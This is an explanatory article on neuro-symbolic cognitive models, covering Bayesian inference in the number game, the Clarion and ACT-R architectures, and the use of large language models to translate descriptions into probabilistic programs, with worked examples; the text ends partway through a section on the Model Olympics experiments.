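# Neuro-symbolic models of human cognition and the use of large language models as their neural part

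## Neural, symbolic and hybrid models of the mind

A neuro-symbolic model of cognition is a computer model of human thought that combines a neural network, which learns patterns from examples, with a symbolic model, which applies explicit rules to discrete elements such as words, propositions or lines of code. Cognitive scientists have worked on such hybrids since the 1990s. Since about 2020, researchers have also used large language models (LLMs), the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as the neural part. An LLM can take almost any sentence of ordinary language as input, and LLMs are now part of models of how people reason, converse and choose.

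### Cognitive models and how researchers judge them

A cognitive model describes a mental process precisely enough to produce behaviour. Researchers can run the model with chosen settings to simulate what people would do, or fit it by finding the settings that best account for what people did.

A well-known example is the number game, devised by the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. A hidden computer program produces numbers between 1 and 100. Participants see a few of them and then judge whether the program is likely to produce various others. After seeing only 60, participants can't judge most other numbers with confidence. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, the number 20 seems likely and 53 does not. After 60, 52, 57 and 55, the number 53 seems likely and 20 does not. A model of the game has to give the probability that a person will answer "yes" to each number.

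Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, used three measures to score several such models against human answers to 51 sets of numbers that they had kept out of the fitting. The log-likelihood sums the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the answers people chose, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The correlation tracks whether the model's probabilities rise and fall with the share of people who said yes. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is a typical distance between those probabilities and shares. These measures can rank models differently, so a claim that a model "fits" human data means little unless the measure is known. For example, Tenenbaum's own probabilistic model correlated better with people than a network that had learned only from human answers (0.66 against 0.54) and was slightly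 ahead on log-likelihood, but its RMSE was worse (0.302 against 0.221).

It also depends on a linking hypothesis, the stated rule that maps a model's output onto a human response. In the number game the rule is almost trivial (the model's probability of "yes" should match the share of people who say it). Elsewhere the rule makes a theoretical claim, as when a researcher assumes that people read improbable words more slowly. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, warn that a strong fit under one linking hypothesis may vanish under another, and that a model can fit well on average while failing on the contrast the experiment was built to test.

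The researcher therefore also runs a posterior predictive check, which involves simulating data from the fitted model and looking for the patterns that people showed. This can reveal that the best of the candidate models is still a bad one.

### Symbolic models and the language of thought

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* (Pavlick, 2023) describes how symbolic models represent concepts as discrete constituents and manipulate them with abstract operations such as logic. A symbolic model builds "Jo loves Sam" and "Sam loves Jo" from the same three constituents, the same two roles (lover and loved) and the same rule for combining them, so a model that can represent one sentence can also represent the other.

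The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed in 1975 that all human thinking works this way. Under his language-of-thought hypothesis, people think in internal symbols that combine by rules, much as words combine into sentences or instructions into programs. The idea has shaped decades of models and underlies a long dispute about neural networks. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn later argued that these networks could not be models of the mind because they lacked such systematic combination.

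Symbolic models are appealing because people can read them. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied puzzles in which people infer a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. In one puzzle, the right rule picks out the least common object. A program that picks the rightmost object instead gets the first two worked examples right and the third wrong. It also reproduces a wrong answer that participants gave, so it offers a specific, checkable account of their mistake.

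### Bayes' rule and probabilistic programs

People rarely have enough evidence to be sure of a rule, so many symbolic models attach probabilities to their hypotheses. Bayes' rule gives the way to revise them:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here P(h) is the prior, the belief in hypothesis h before seeing the data d. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of d if h is true. P(h | d) is the posterior, the belief in h after seeing d. The divisor P(d) only makes the posteriors add up to one.

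Suppose the number game has only two hypotheses, "even numbers" and "multiples of 10", and the first seems three times as plausible at the start. Suppose also that the hidden program draws at random from whichever set is right, with repeats allowed. There are 50 even numbers and 10 multiples of 10 up to 100, so on each draw, every even number has a probability of 1/50 under the first hypothesis, and every multiple of 10 has a probability of 1/10 under the second.

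| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of 60 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior after 60 | Posterior after 60, 80, 10, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 0.75 | 1/50 | 0.015 | 0.375 | 0.005 |
| Multiples of 10 | 0.25 | 1/10 | 0.025 | 0.625 | 0.995 |

All four numbers are even, so they are consistent with the broader hypothesis. That hypothesis ends up less probable because it spreads its probability over five times as many numbers, and four round numbers in a row would be a strange coincidence if any even number could have come up. To predict whether the program might also produce 52, the model adds up the posteriors of the hypotheses that allow 52. The resulting probability falls from 0.375 after one example to 0.005 after four. Tenenbaum's full model does the same sum over 5,084 hypotheses.

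A probabilistic program expresses such a model as code that makes random choices. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three parts: a model of the world, the evidence to condition on, and a query. In the example above, the world model picks "even numbers" with probability 0.75 or "multiples of 10" with probability 0.25 and then draws a number. The condition is that the number was 60, and the query is which rule the program picked.

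The simplest way to answer the query is to run the program many times and discard every run that contradicts the evidence. Of 10,000 runs, about 400 will produce 60, and about 250 of those will have used the multiples of 10, which gives the 0.625 in the table. The method is general but wasteful, since matching all four numbers in order would take about 40,000 runs for each one kept. Wong and colleagues treat programs of this kind as a probabilistic language of thought that can represent new situations and revise beliefs about them coherently.

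### From beliefs to choices

A posterior does not yet say what a person will do. Consider a barista who has iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay, and whose customer asks for iced tea. Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke (2025), in *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering*, use this case to study why people answer "no" and then offer the iced coffee. A probabilistic model of the barista scores each possible reply by its utility, roughly how much it helps the customer, and then turns the scores into probabilities of choice. The usual rule for that last step is the softmax:

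P(choice i) = exp(α × score of i) / sum over all j of exp(α × score of j)

If iced coffee scores 2, soda 1 and Chardonnay 0, then with α = 1 the barista mentions them with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With α = 3, the probability of iced coffee rises to 0.95. With α = 0, the scores have no effect, and each drink has a probability of one third. The parameter α measures how decisively people follow their preferences, and researchers usually estimate it from the data. It lets a model account for people who do not always pick the best option.

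### Neural networks and next-token prediction

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted links. Each unit multiplies the activations it receives by the weights of their links, adds the results, and passes on a value that depends on the sum. A learning procedure compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. What the network learns is stored in its weights rather than in rules written by people, and a modern network has millions to trillions of weights.

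LLMs learn from one task, predicting the next token of a text. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training on trillions of tokens raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and reason step by step in text.

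An LLM therefore assigns a probability to any piece of text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given those before it. For example, if an LLM gives "coffee" a probability of 0.5 after "No, but we have iced", and then gives a full stop a probability of 0.8, the probability of the whole ending is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Each further token multiplies the total by another number below one, so long answers tend to be less probable than short ones, regardless of their quality. Researchers often use a token's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. With logarithms to base 2, the surprisal of "coffee" here is 1 bit, and a token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits.

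The probabilities also depend on a setting called the temperature, which is 1/α in the softmax above. In the café study, Tsvilodub and colleagues ran their LLM at a temperature of 0.1. At that setting, a one-point lead in score gives odds of about 22,000 to 1, so the model gives almost the same output every time.

Researchers can get a judgement from an LLM by reading off the probabilities of the candidate answers, by asking the question many times and counting the replies, or, where the developer gives access, by measuring distances between the model's internal representations. Each method needs its own linking hypothesis. Prompting looks the most natural because the model receives the same instructions as the participants, but Shah and colleagues point out that the results can shift with the prompt's wording and format, and that a general tendency to answer yes can make a model look more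 human than it is.

### Marr's levels of analysis

Much of the argument over these models depends on what they are models of. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the steps and representations the system uses to reach a solution, and the implementation level describes how these are physically realised. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, repeat Marr's comparison with bird flight, in which using aerodynamics to explain why wings give lift is different from explaining how feathers, muscles and bones work together.

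In the number game, the computational problem is to infer a set from a few of its members, and Bayes' rule describes the ideal answer. Whether people weigh thousands of hypotheses or try only two or three is a question about the algorithm, and how their neurons do this is a question about implementation. A model's formalism does not determine which level it describes. Bayes' rule may be meant as a statement of the ideal or as a procedure that people carry out in their heads, and a good fit to human answers is compatible with both. Neural networks make the levels even harder to separate because, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes, they blur the line between algorithm and implementation.

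### Why combine the two

The main practical problem with symbolic and probabilistic models is that much of their content has to be specified by hand. For the café, a modeller has to list the questions the customer could have asked, the replies the barista could give, which replies are true given the stock, and how useful each drink would be to someone who wants iced tea. A bookshop would need new lists. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) describes three ways to fill them in. The modeller can write them by hand, run extra experiments in which people supply the missing knowledge, or ask a language model. Experiments are slow and expensive. When modellers write the lists by hand, they sometimes choose the alternatives to optimise the model's predictions, so part of the model's success is due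 to the list rather than the theory.

LeGris and colleagues analysed data from more than 1,700 people, who gave 6,261 distinct wrong answers to the grid puzzles, far too many for anyone to write a program for each. So they had an LLM suggest small edits to a correct program and kept only the edited programs that produced exactly the participant's answer when run. These programs accounted for about half of the wrong attempts.

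Probabilistic models have other limits. Exact inference over a large set of hypotheses is often intractable, and the tidy rules and distributions that make a model readable may be only first approximations to what people know. Human inference also depends on subject matter in ways that a pure rule does not capture, as when people accept a bad argument because its conclusion is true. However, these models make it easy to test different assumptions about what people bring to a task, and they can learn from one or a few examples.

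Neural networks are strong where symbolic models are weak. They accept open-ended input, hold a vast amount of everyday knowledge, and answer quickly once trained. But they are opaque. An LLM may solve a problem by quite different steps from a person, and its answers may not show this. Networks also need far more data. LLMs are trained on trillions of words, while a human learner needs roughly 10 to 100 million.

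The criticism that LLMs are inconsistent goes out of date quickly. In 2023 Wong and colleagues wrote that LLMs handled some inputs impressively and then failed completely on trivial variations of them. Two years later Griffiths and colleagues judged that LLMs were no longer extremely sensitive to wording, though a misspelling or a change of tone could still alter their behaviour unexpectedly. The case for hybrids therefore now rests more on the difficulty of seeing how LLMs work than on what they cannot do.

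### Senses of "neuro-symbolic"

The term covers much more than models of the mind. The computer scientist Henry Kautz listed six ways to combine neural and symbolic parts, from ordinary neural networks to a complete fusion of network and symbolic reasoner. The vocabulary is unsettled. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as an example of a network that serves as a subroutine of a symbolic problem solver, while *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2025) describes the same program as having a symbolic search inside a neural network.

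Many AI researchers use "neuro-symbolic" in a stricter sense, in which a network supplies degrees of belief and formal logic does the reasoning. *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) formalizes this. In the simplest case, one lists every combination of true and false for the basic statements, keeps those that satisfy a logical formula, and adds up the network's degrees of belief in them. The paper's example formula is that someone is happy only if they have coffee or a publication. Suppose a network that processes a camera image gives "happy" a probability of 0.8, "coffee" 0.5 and "publication" 0.2, and that the three are treated as independent. The formula is false only when someone is happy with neither coffee nor a publication, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32, so it holds with probability 0.68. Engineers build such systems to give correct answers, but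 a cognitive model should give the answers people give, including their mistakes.

The sense that matters for the rest of this subject comes from the café study. There a neuro-symbolic model has neural components, usually LLMs, inside a symbolic analysis of a task. The analysis acts as a scaffold that fixes which steps the model computes and in what order, and the networks carry out some of the steps. An LLM can take any of five roles in or around such a structure:

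- As the implicit level of a cognitive architecture, it stands for fast, intuitive thinking beneath a level of explicit rules, which is how Sun (2024), in *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*, would use it.
- As a translator, it turns sentences into code, such as statements of a probabilistic program, and leaves the inference to the program.
- As a proposer, it generates the candidates that a modeller would otherwise list by hand, for instance the replies a barista might give.
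- As an evaluator, it scores candidates, for example for how useful an iced coffee is to someone who wanted iced tea, or for whether a reply is true.
- As a predictor of choices, it gives a probability to each response a person might make, sometimes after further training on the results of psychological experiments.

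## Cognitive architectures with a neural level and a rule level

A cognitive architecture is a computer model of the whole mind. The modeller keeps its memories and processes the same across tasks, but changes the facts and rules in them. For instance, a model of mental arithmetic and a model of driving would share a memory system, with the same rate of forgetting. This makes an architecture harder to tailor to a single experiment than a model built for that experiment alone.

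Two well-known architectures are Clarion, which Ron Sun has developed since the 1990s, and ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson first developed. Clarion combines neural networks with explicit rules, and the proposals to use an LLM as an architecture's implicit level build on it.

### The two levels of Clarion

Clarion has four subsystems, which deal with actions, factual knowledge, motives, and the monitoring of the other three. Each has two levels. The top level uses rules to represent explicit knowledge, which people can state. The bottom level uses a neural network to represent implicit knowledge, which people can use but not easily put into words. Most units in such a network have no meaning that anyone could name, so Sun considers it a good model of skills that people cannot explain.

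Sun, Merrill and Peterson (1998), in *A Bottom-Up Model of Skill Learning*, describe how the action subsystem learns to steer a simulated submarine through a minefield. The instruments show fuel, range, bearing and seven sonar readings of how close the mines are. Clarion repeats this cycle:

1. It takes in the current state, x, from the instruments.
2. The network computes a value Q(x, a) for each possible action a, which estimates the reward that will follow.
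3. The rule level finds the rules whose conditions match x and lists the actions they recommend.
4. Clarion combines the two levels and chooses an action.
5. It performs the action and registers the new state, y, and any reward, r.
6. It adjusts the network's weights.
7. It adds or revises rules.

The adjustment in step 6 depends on how far the outcome differed from the estimate:

error = r + γ × (highest Q in the new state y) − Q(x, a)

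Here γ is a number below one that discounts later rewards. Suppose the network's value for a left turn is 0.4. The turn brings no immediate reward but leads to a state whose best action has a value of 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.32, so the network raises its value for turning left. Over many attempts, credit for reaching the target spreads back to the early moves.

There are several ways to combine the levels in step 4. Slusarz and Sun (2001), in *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Learning*, used a weighted sum:

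value of a = 0.2 × (1 if a rule recommends a, otherwise 0) + 0.8 × Q(x, a)

If the network assigns a Q-value of 0.5 to turning left and 0.6 to turning right, and a rule recommends left, then left scores 0.60 and right 0.48. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Slusarz and Sun set its temperature to 0.01, so the model almost always turns left. Without the rule, it would turn right almost as reliably. With these weights, a rule can overturn the network's preference only if the two Q-values differ by less than 0.25.

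### How Clarion extracts rules

Clarion can learn a skill first and the rules for it afterwards. When an action's result is better by a set margin than the network's prediction, and no rule covers the case, Clarion creates a rule whose condition is the exact state in which the action succeeded.

This rule is far too narrow, since it would apply again only if every instrument showed the same reading. Clarion therefore counts how often the rule succeeds and fails, and does the same for close variants that allow one reading more or one fewer. It compares two conditions, A and B, with a measure of information gain:

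IG(A, B) = log2[(successes of A + 1) / (uses of A + 2)] − log2[(successes of B + 1) / (uses of B + 2)]

Adding 1 to the number of successes and 2 to the number of occasions prevents a single lucky success from making a rule look perfect. For example, suppose turning left succeeded on 7 of the 8 occasions when a rule applied, but on only 9 of 18 occasions overall. The fractions are then 8/10 and 10/20, and the gain is log2(1.6), or about 0.68. If the gain exceeds a threshold, Clarion counts the rule as successful and widens its condition when a wider variant looks better. It narrows the condition of an unsuccessful rule, and deletes the rule once no state can match it. Rules therefore appear and change in single steps, while the network changes gradually.

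### How well Clarion matched people

Sun and colleagues found several similarities to human learners in the minefield task. Slusarz and Sun give more detailed figures for a task from Stanley and colleagues (1989). Participants ran a simulated sugar factory and tried to hold its output at a target level by choosing the size of the workforce. Each new output was twice the workforce level minus the previous output, plus random noise of up to one level. The same workforce could therefore produce very different amounts of sugar, which made the rule hard to see. In a second version, participants tried to keep a simulated person "very friendly", and the same equation determined the person's mood.

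One group had no special instructions, and another had to explain its thinking aloud. A third studied 12 correct examples, and a fourth learned the simple rule of choosing the level halfway between the current output and the target. The table shows the average number of on-target responses in each block of 10.

| Group | People, factory | Clarion, factory | People, person | Clarion, person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
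| No instructions | 1.97 | 2.28 | 2.85 | 2.61 |
| Thinking aloud | 2.57 | 2.95 | 3.75 | 4.19 |
| Examples | 4.63 | 4.09 | 5.33 | 5.43 |
| Simple rule | 4.00 | 4.07 | 5.91 | 5.07 |

Anyone who always followed the halfway rule would be on target more than eight times in ten, even allowing for noise and rounding. In the last row, people were on target only four to six times in ten. So was Clarion, although the modellers had put the rule directly into its top level, probably because the rule carries only a fifth of the weight.

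The rest of the fit is less impressive. To simulate thinking aloud, Slusarz and Sun raised the threshold for deleting rules, because they assumed that talking makes people test more rules. This partly built in the direction of the effect. In the person version, people did better with the rule than with the examples, whereas Clarion did better with the examples. The results are also not a test of rule extraction, because the top level in this version of Clarion tried out equations from a list that the modellers had written to suit such experiments, and the list included the correct equation.

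### ACT-R

ACT-R has separate modules for vision, movement, goals and memory, each with a buffer that holds a small amount of information. A central system compares the buffers with a set of production rules, which each pair a condition with an action, and carries out one rule at a time. When several rules match, the system chooses between them based on their utilities. *Enabling High-Level Machine Reasoning with Cognitive Neuro-Symbolic Systems* (Oltramari, 2023) gives an example of a rule for a car that has power but won't start, which is to check the spark plugs if the engine holds compression and the fuel system works.

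Facts are symbolic too, but each has a numerical activation that determines whether and how quickly ACT-R can retrieve it. Activation rises with use and decays with time. Its main component is

base-level activation = ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + ...)

where each t is the time since one use of the fact. A fact used one day and four days ago has an activation of ln(1 + 0.5) = 0.41, while a fact used only four days ago has ln(0.5) = −0.69. ACT-R adds a bonus for facts related to the current context, plus some noise, and retrieves the most active fact that fits the request, provided it exceeds a threshold.

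ACT-R is therefore also a hybrid of symbols and numbers, but its numbers belong to facts and rules that a researcher can read. If an ACT-R model makes a mistake, the researcher can look up which fact it failed to retrieve. Nothing in Clarion's bottom level corresponds to a single fact. ACT-R models have also simulated the sugar factory task by storing past trials and retrieving similar ones, so success on this task does not show that implicit knowledge requires a neural network.

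### The dual-process argument

The psychological case for two levels comes from dual-process theory, which Daniel Kahneman popularized. It distinguishes quick, effortless, associative thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking that follows rules (System 2). The two can conflict, as when an argument is valid but its conclusion is hard to believe. Sun (2024) argues in *Dual-process theories, cognitive architectures, and hybrid neural-symbolic models* that the distinction between the two systems gives a principled reason to choose one of the many ways to connect a neural network to a symbolic model.

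There is good evidence that deliberate and implicit learning interact. Berry and Broadbent (1988) had participants control a simulated person whose mood depended either on the participant's latest input or on the one before. Advising some participants to look for a pattern improved their scores in the first case, where the pattern was easy to notice, and lowered them in the second.

This does not show that one kind of thinking is neural and the other symbolic. *Dual Learning Processes in Interactive Skill Acquisition* (2008) is a useful comparison.

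The two forms of learning in that experiment were storing events in declarative memory and learning more slowly from reward. Both took place during training, and how much attention people had to spare affected which one dominated their choices. ACT-R has counterparts for both without a separate neural level, with stored facts for the first and rule utilities for the second.

Speed does not reliably distinguish implicit from explicit processes either. Sun notes that intuition can be slow, as when a solution comes to mind after a long pause. In Clarion's simulations, implicit processes are generally faster at choosing actions, but not at reasoning about facts.

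Fast thinking may also involve logic. *Dual-process theories of thought as potential architectures for developing neuro-symbolic AI models* (Gronchi and Perini, 2024) discusses the psychologist Wim De Neys's "logical intuition" model, in which fast thinking (System 1) produces some answers from associations and others from elementary logic and probability. In this model, people can sense a conflict between two intuitions before they deliberate. Gronchi and Perini ask what the symbolic part is for if a network can solve structured problems by itself. Dual-process theory may still describe human thinking well, but it does not determine which formalism a modeller should use for each half.

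### Early proposals for adding LLMs

In *Synergistic Integration of Large Language Models and Cognitive Architectures for Robust AI*, Romero, Zimmerman and colleagues (2023) describe three ways to combine an LLM with a cognitive architecture. Their running example is a phone assistant for people with visual impairments.

| Approach | Place of the LLM | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | It takes over modules such as perception or memory, or receives the architecture's memory contents in its prompts | Errors in one module can spread to the others |
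| Agency | LLMs and symbolic programs act as small agents that form coalitions and compete for attention | Coordination between agents remains an open question |
| Neuro-symbolic | It forms the bottom level of a Clarion-like architecture, below a level of rules | The whole system relies heavily on the LLM |

In the neuro-symbolic version, the LLM might suggest bus routes with fewer changes because it is snowing. If the suggestion works, the architecture turns it into a rule, which it can later widen to cover rain or narrow to days with heavy traffic. Clarion already learned rules this way, but here the LLM suggests the actions. The procedure needs a signal of success, which is often missing in conversation, so Romero and colleagues suggest feedback from a person or a second LLM. They illustrated parts of their proposals with ChatGPT but did not compare any of them with human behaviour.

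### An LLM inside Clarion

*Enhancing Computational Cognitive Architectures with LLMs* (Sun, 2025) develops the neuro-symbolic option in detail, replacing most of the small networks in Clarion's bottom level with LLMs. Each LLM is fine-tuned for a different job, such as intuitive reasoning or choosing familiar actions. The small networks could not hold anything like a person's stock of implicit knowledge, and Clarion could not converse.

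The two versions also differ in how the levels exchange information. In the original Clarion, a concept at the top level activates a set of features in the network, and active features can activate a concept. In the new version, the top level sends the LLM a prompt and receives text back. Sun compares this to an inner dialogue between the explicit and the implicit mind.

One of his two examples is a request to fetch a knife in an unfamiliar house:

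1. The action subsystem has no rule for this house. It prompts its LLM, which recommends thinking about the problem first.
2. The request passes through working memory to the reasoning subsystem, which has no relevant facts either.
3. The reasoning subsystem's LLM suggests trying the kitchen.
4. The suggestion returns to the action subsystem, which sends the agent there. The process repeats until the agent finds the knife.
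5. Success satisfies a motive and so produces an internal reward. The reward trains the action LLM, and Clarion extracts rules from what that LLM has learned, in some cases simply by asking an LLM to state them.

The other example is a puzzle about planting four trees at equal distances from one another. The LLM tries several methods, such as analogy or dividing up the problem, and another LLM merges the results. Sun uses both examples to explain the design. He does not report success rates or fit the model to human data.

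Sun's case for treating LLMs as intuition is theoretical. He argues that human intuition comes from extensive repeated experience, and that the enormous body of text LLMs are trained on contains many people's intuitions. LLMs also share some human habits, such as letting the content of an argument affect judgements of its logic. One objection is that newer LLMs can do difficult mathematics. Sun replies that trained intuition can too, since an experienced mathematician may see an implication before analysing it. That reply suits sudden insight better than a model that writes out many intermediate steps before answering. It also makes the claim hard to test, because any success at reasoning could count as trained intuition.

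Sun presents the earlier validation of Clarion as an advantage of the new version. The overall structure may carry over, but the quantitative fits do not, because they came from particular networks and settings. The sugar factory network started with random weights, had 40 units in its middle layer, and improved over 200 trials roughly as people did. An LLM starts with knowledge of factories, equations and perhaps the experiment itself, so there is no reason to expect the same learning curve. The new action subsystem also picks one level or the other at random instead of using the weighted sum. The levels are less distinct than before, because the top level may store its knowledge as ordinary sentences and use an LLM to merge the results.

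### Tests since the proposal

No published study seems to have run the old learning tasks on the new Clarion, which would be the natural test. The nearest experiment is in *Rule Extraction from Large Language Models within the Clarion Cognitive Architecture* (Killian and Sun, 2025). It used SBERT, a language network much smaller than an LLM, to predict from people's essays whether they scored high on openness to experience. To extract rules, Killian and Sun hid short phrases one at a time and kept those whose absence worsened the prediction most. In three examples chosen to show a benefit, adding the rules raised the number of correct predictions from 311 to 315 of 494 essays, from 294 to 298 of 494, and from 154 to 156 of 247. These gains are too small to show that the rules improve prediction, though the rules may help to explain the predictions. The experiment also classified people rather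 than simulating how they think.

Other researchers use LLMs to write an architecture's rules without changing the architecture. *NL2CA* (2025) turns people's descriptions of their own experiences into production rules, partly because models built without human data may match human behaviour poorly. *NL2GenSym* (2025) generates rules for the architecture Soar and notes that most earlier work on the idea was conceptual.

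*Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes using ChatGPT to translate a simple counting model between ACT-R and Soar, six times in each direction. Syntax errors were common at first (67% in one direction and 72% in the other), but every attempt produced a working model after experts corrected the output and revised the prompts. The experts checked that the translated models ran, preserved the logic of the task and counted correctly. They did not compare the models' timing or mistakes with people's.

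## Language models that turn descriptions into probabilistic programs

In the new version of Clarion, an LLM produces intuitive answers. Other cognitive scientists use LLMs only to translate descriptions into probabilistic programs, which then do the reasoning.

### Rational meaning construction

Wong and colleagues proposed this division of labour in 2023 and called it rational meaning construction. An LLM trained on code as well as prose takes each sentence and produces a statement in a probabilistic programming language. Each statement belongs to one of the three parts of a probabilistic program:

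| Sentence | Kind | Simplified statement |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes are either strong or weak. | Definition, for the world model | strength(person) = 2 or 1, with equal probability |
| Ana beat Ben. | Condition | condition(beat(Ana, Ben)) |
| Is Ana strong? | Query | query(strength(Ana) = 2) |

The LLM only translates language into a probabilistic program, and inference on that program produces the answer. If the answer is wrong, the error is in the translation, the program's assumptions or the inference, and a researcher can read the code to find out which. Many sentences have more than one reasonable translation, so the LLM in effect defines a probability distribution over translations.

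The psychological argument for this design is that thought does not depend on language. Infants understand physical objects and other people's goals before they can talk. Brain imaging also points to a network specialized for sentences, separate from the networks that support other kinds of thinking. If thought is separate from language, an LLM is a more plausible model of how people turn words into thoughts than of the thinking that follows.

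Wong and colleagues use a language model to translate descriptions of tug-of-war matches, family trees, objects on a table and people pursuing plans into probabilistic programs. They describe the paper as prospective, and its examples illustrate the idea without being fitted to human data.

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) describes the first comparison with people, which he ran with Cedegao Zhang, Wong and Gabriel Grand. People were given descriptions of tables holding stacks of red and yellow blocks and judged, for example, whether a bump would knock more red or more yellow blocks to the floor. Some descriptions were vague ("a tall stack of red blocks"), while others gave exact numbers and positions. An LLM translated each description into code for a scene, and a simulator computed what would happen. When its outputs were averaged over a few translations and simulations,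 the model predicted people's judgements almost as well as an earlier model had for pictures of such scenes.

Tenenbaum contrasts this with a 2025 study by Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, in which LLMs that accept images matched people poorly on questions such as whether a tower of blocks was stable. The contrast is suggestive, but the two studies used different questions and inputs. In the first study, the researchers had also supplied the physics simulator, so the LLM only had to describe the scene.

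### Why a new fact needs a new variable

Suppose that Ana and Ben are each equally likely to be strong (a pull of 2) or weak (a pull of 1). The harder pull wins, and a coin toss settles ties. The table gives the probability that Ana beats Ben in each case, first when Ben is healthy and then when an injury halves his pull.

| Ana | Ben | Prior | Ana wins, Ben healthy | Ana wins, Ben injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
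| Strong | Strong | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Strong | Weak | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Weak | Strong | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Weak | Weak | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

All four cases have the same prior, so we can apply Bayes' rule using only the last two columns. If Ben was healthy, the probability that Ana is strong after her win is (1/2 + 1) / (1/2 + 1 + 0 + 1/2) = 0.75. If he was injured, her win is weaker evidence that she is strong, and the probability is (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1) = 0.57.

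A program that contains only strengths and results can't take an injury into account. An LLM could translate "Ben was injured" into condition(injured(Ben)), but the program has no definition of "injured" and would stop with an error. Someone has to add a variable for injuries, decide how common they are, and specify how they affect how hard a person pulls. If Ben has a 5% chance of being injured, the extended program gives Ana a probability of 0.73 when nobody mentions an injury and 0.57 when somebody does.

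A modeller can't list in advance every fact that might matter. Even if the model included injuries from the start, someone might mention an energy drink, a stomach virus or a bad night's sleep. People handle new facts like these easily. Explaining how a mind finds the few relevant considerations among everything it knows is part of what philosophers and AI researchers call the frame problem.

### The Model Synthesis Architecture

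Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, have an LLM write the whole program, including variables that nobody listed in advance. Their Model Synthesis Architecture (MSA) implements a hypothesis from Tyler Brooke-Wilson's doctoral dissertation. On this hypothesis, people do not carry around one giant model of the world. They build a small one for each situation, with only the variables that seem to matter. This involves two approximations:

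P(answer | task, all knowledge) ≈ P(answer | task, relevant knowledge) ≈ P(answer | small program)

The small program's answers are all consistent with one another. If its estimate of an athlete's strength rises, for instance, its forecast for the athlete's next match changes too. But the program may not contain the right variables.

The MSA works in five stages. One of its inputs was a comment by a participant, who wrote that Kay beat Avery in the first tug-of-war match but pulled a shoulder muscle, which limited Kay's pulling from then on. The MSA handled it as follows:

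1. **Parsing.** The LLM turns each fact into a condition and each question into a query. Here the condition is that Kay pulled a shoulder muscle in match 1 and beat Avery. The function for a pulled muscle is only a placeholder at this point, because there is no program yet to define it.
2. **Background knowledge.** The LLM describes in ordinary sentences which variables matter and how they behave. It wrote that such injuries are rare and that they weaken an athlete's pull in later matches.
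3. **Dependency graph.** The LLM lists the variables and what each depends on. An athlete's effective pull depends on strength, effort and any earlier injury.
4. **Program.** The LLM writes code that defines all the placeholders. For Kay, the code gives each athlete a 5% chance of this injury in each match and multiplies an injured athlete's strength by 0.7.
5. **Inference.** A standard algorithm answers the queries by running the program and discarding every run that contradicts a condition.

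The numbers in stage 4 are the LLM's guesses, and they affect the result. In the example with Ana and Ben, a multiplier of 0.7 instead of 0.5 would raise the probability that Ana is strong from 0.57 to 0.67.

The design allows for several candidates at each of the first four stages, with a score to select the best. Most of this selection was not used in the experiments. The LLM generated only one parse, so scoring it made no difference. It generated eight pairs of background description and graph, and the same LLM, prompted with examples, scored each pair. Any program that ran and returned answers was accepted.

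That last test is weak, because a program can run and still misrepresent the facts. Another participant described a canoe racer called Quinn as new to the sport. The LLM sensibly noted that inexperienced racers put in less effort and are probably less strong, but its code defined an inexperienced racer as one whose effort and strength both fall below a threshold. Once the program takes Quinn's inexperience as given, it treats his low effort and weakness as certain, even though the LLM had described weakness as only probable.

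It is also unclear whether the stages correspond to steps in human thought. Wong and colleagues added the dependency graph because it made the programs match the background descriptions more accurately, which is a good practical reason but not evidence that people go through such a step.

### The "Model Olympics" experiments

Wong and colleagues tested the MSA on short written scenarios about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Each scenario gives the results of several matches, followed by eight questions. Three are about the strength of particular athletes, which stays constant across matches. Another three are about effort in tug-of-war and canoe racing, or shooting accuracy in biathlon, which vary between matches. The remaining two are about who would win a new match and by how much.

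| Experiment | Background given | Scenarios | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detailed, including how the variables are distributed and combine | 18, in three sports | 78 |
| 2 | Brief, naming the variables but not how they work | 18, with the same patterns of results | 80 |
| 3 | Brief, plus a new fact that another participant wrote | 9, in tug-of-war and canoe racing | 20 |

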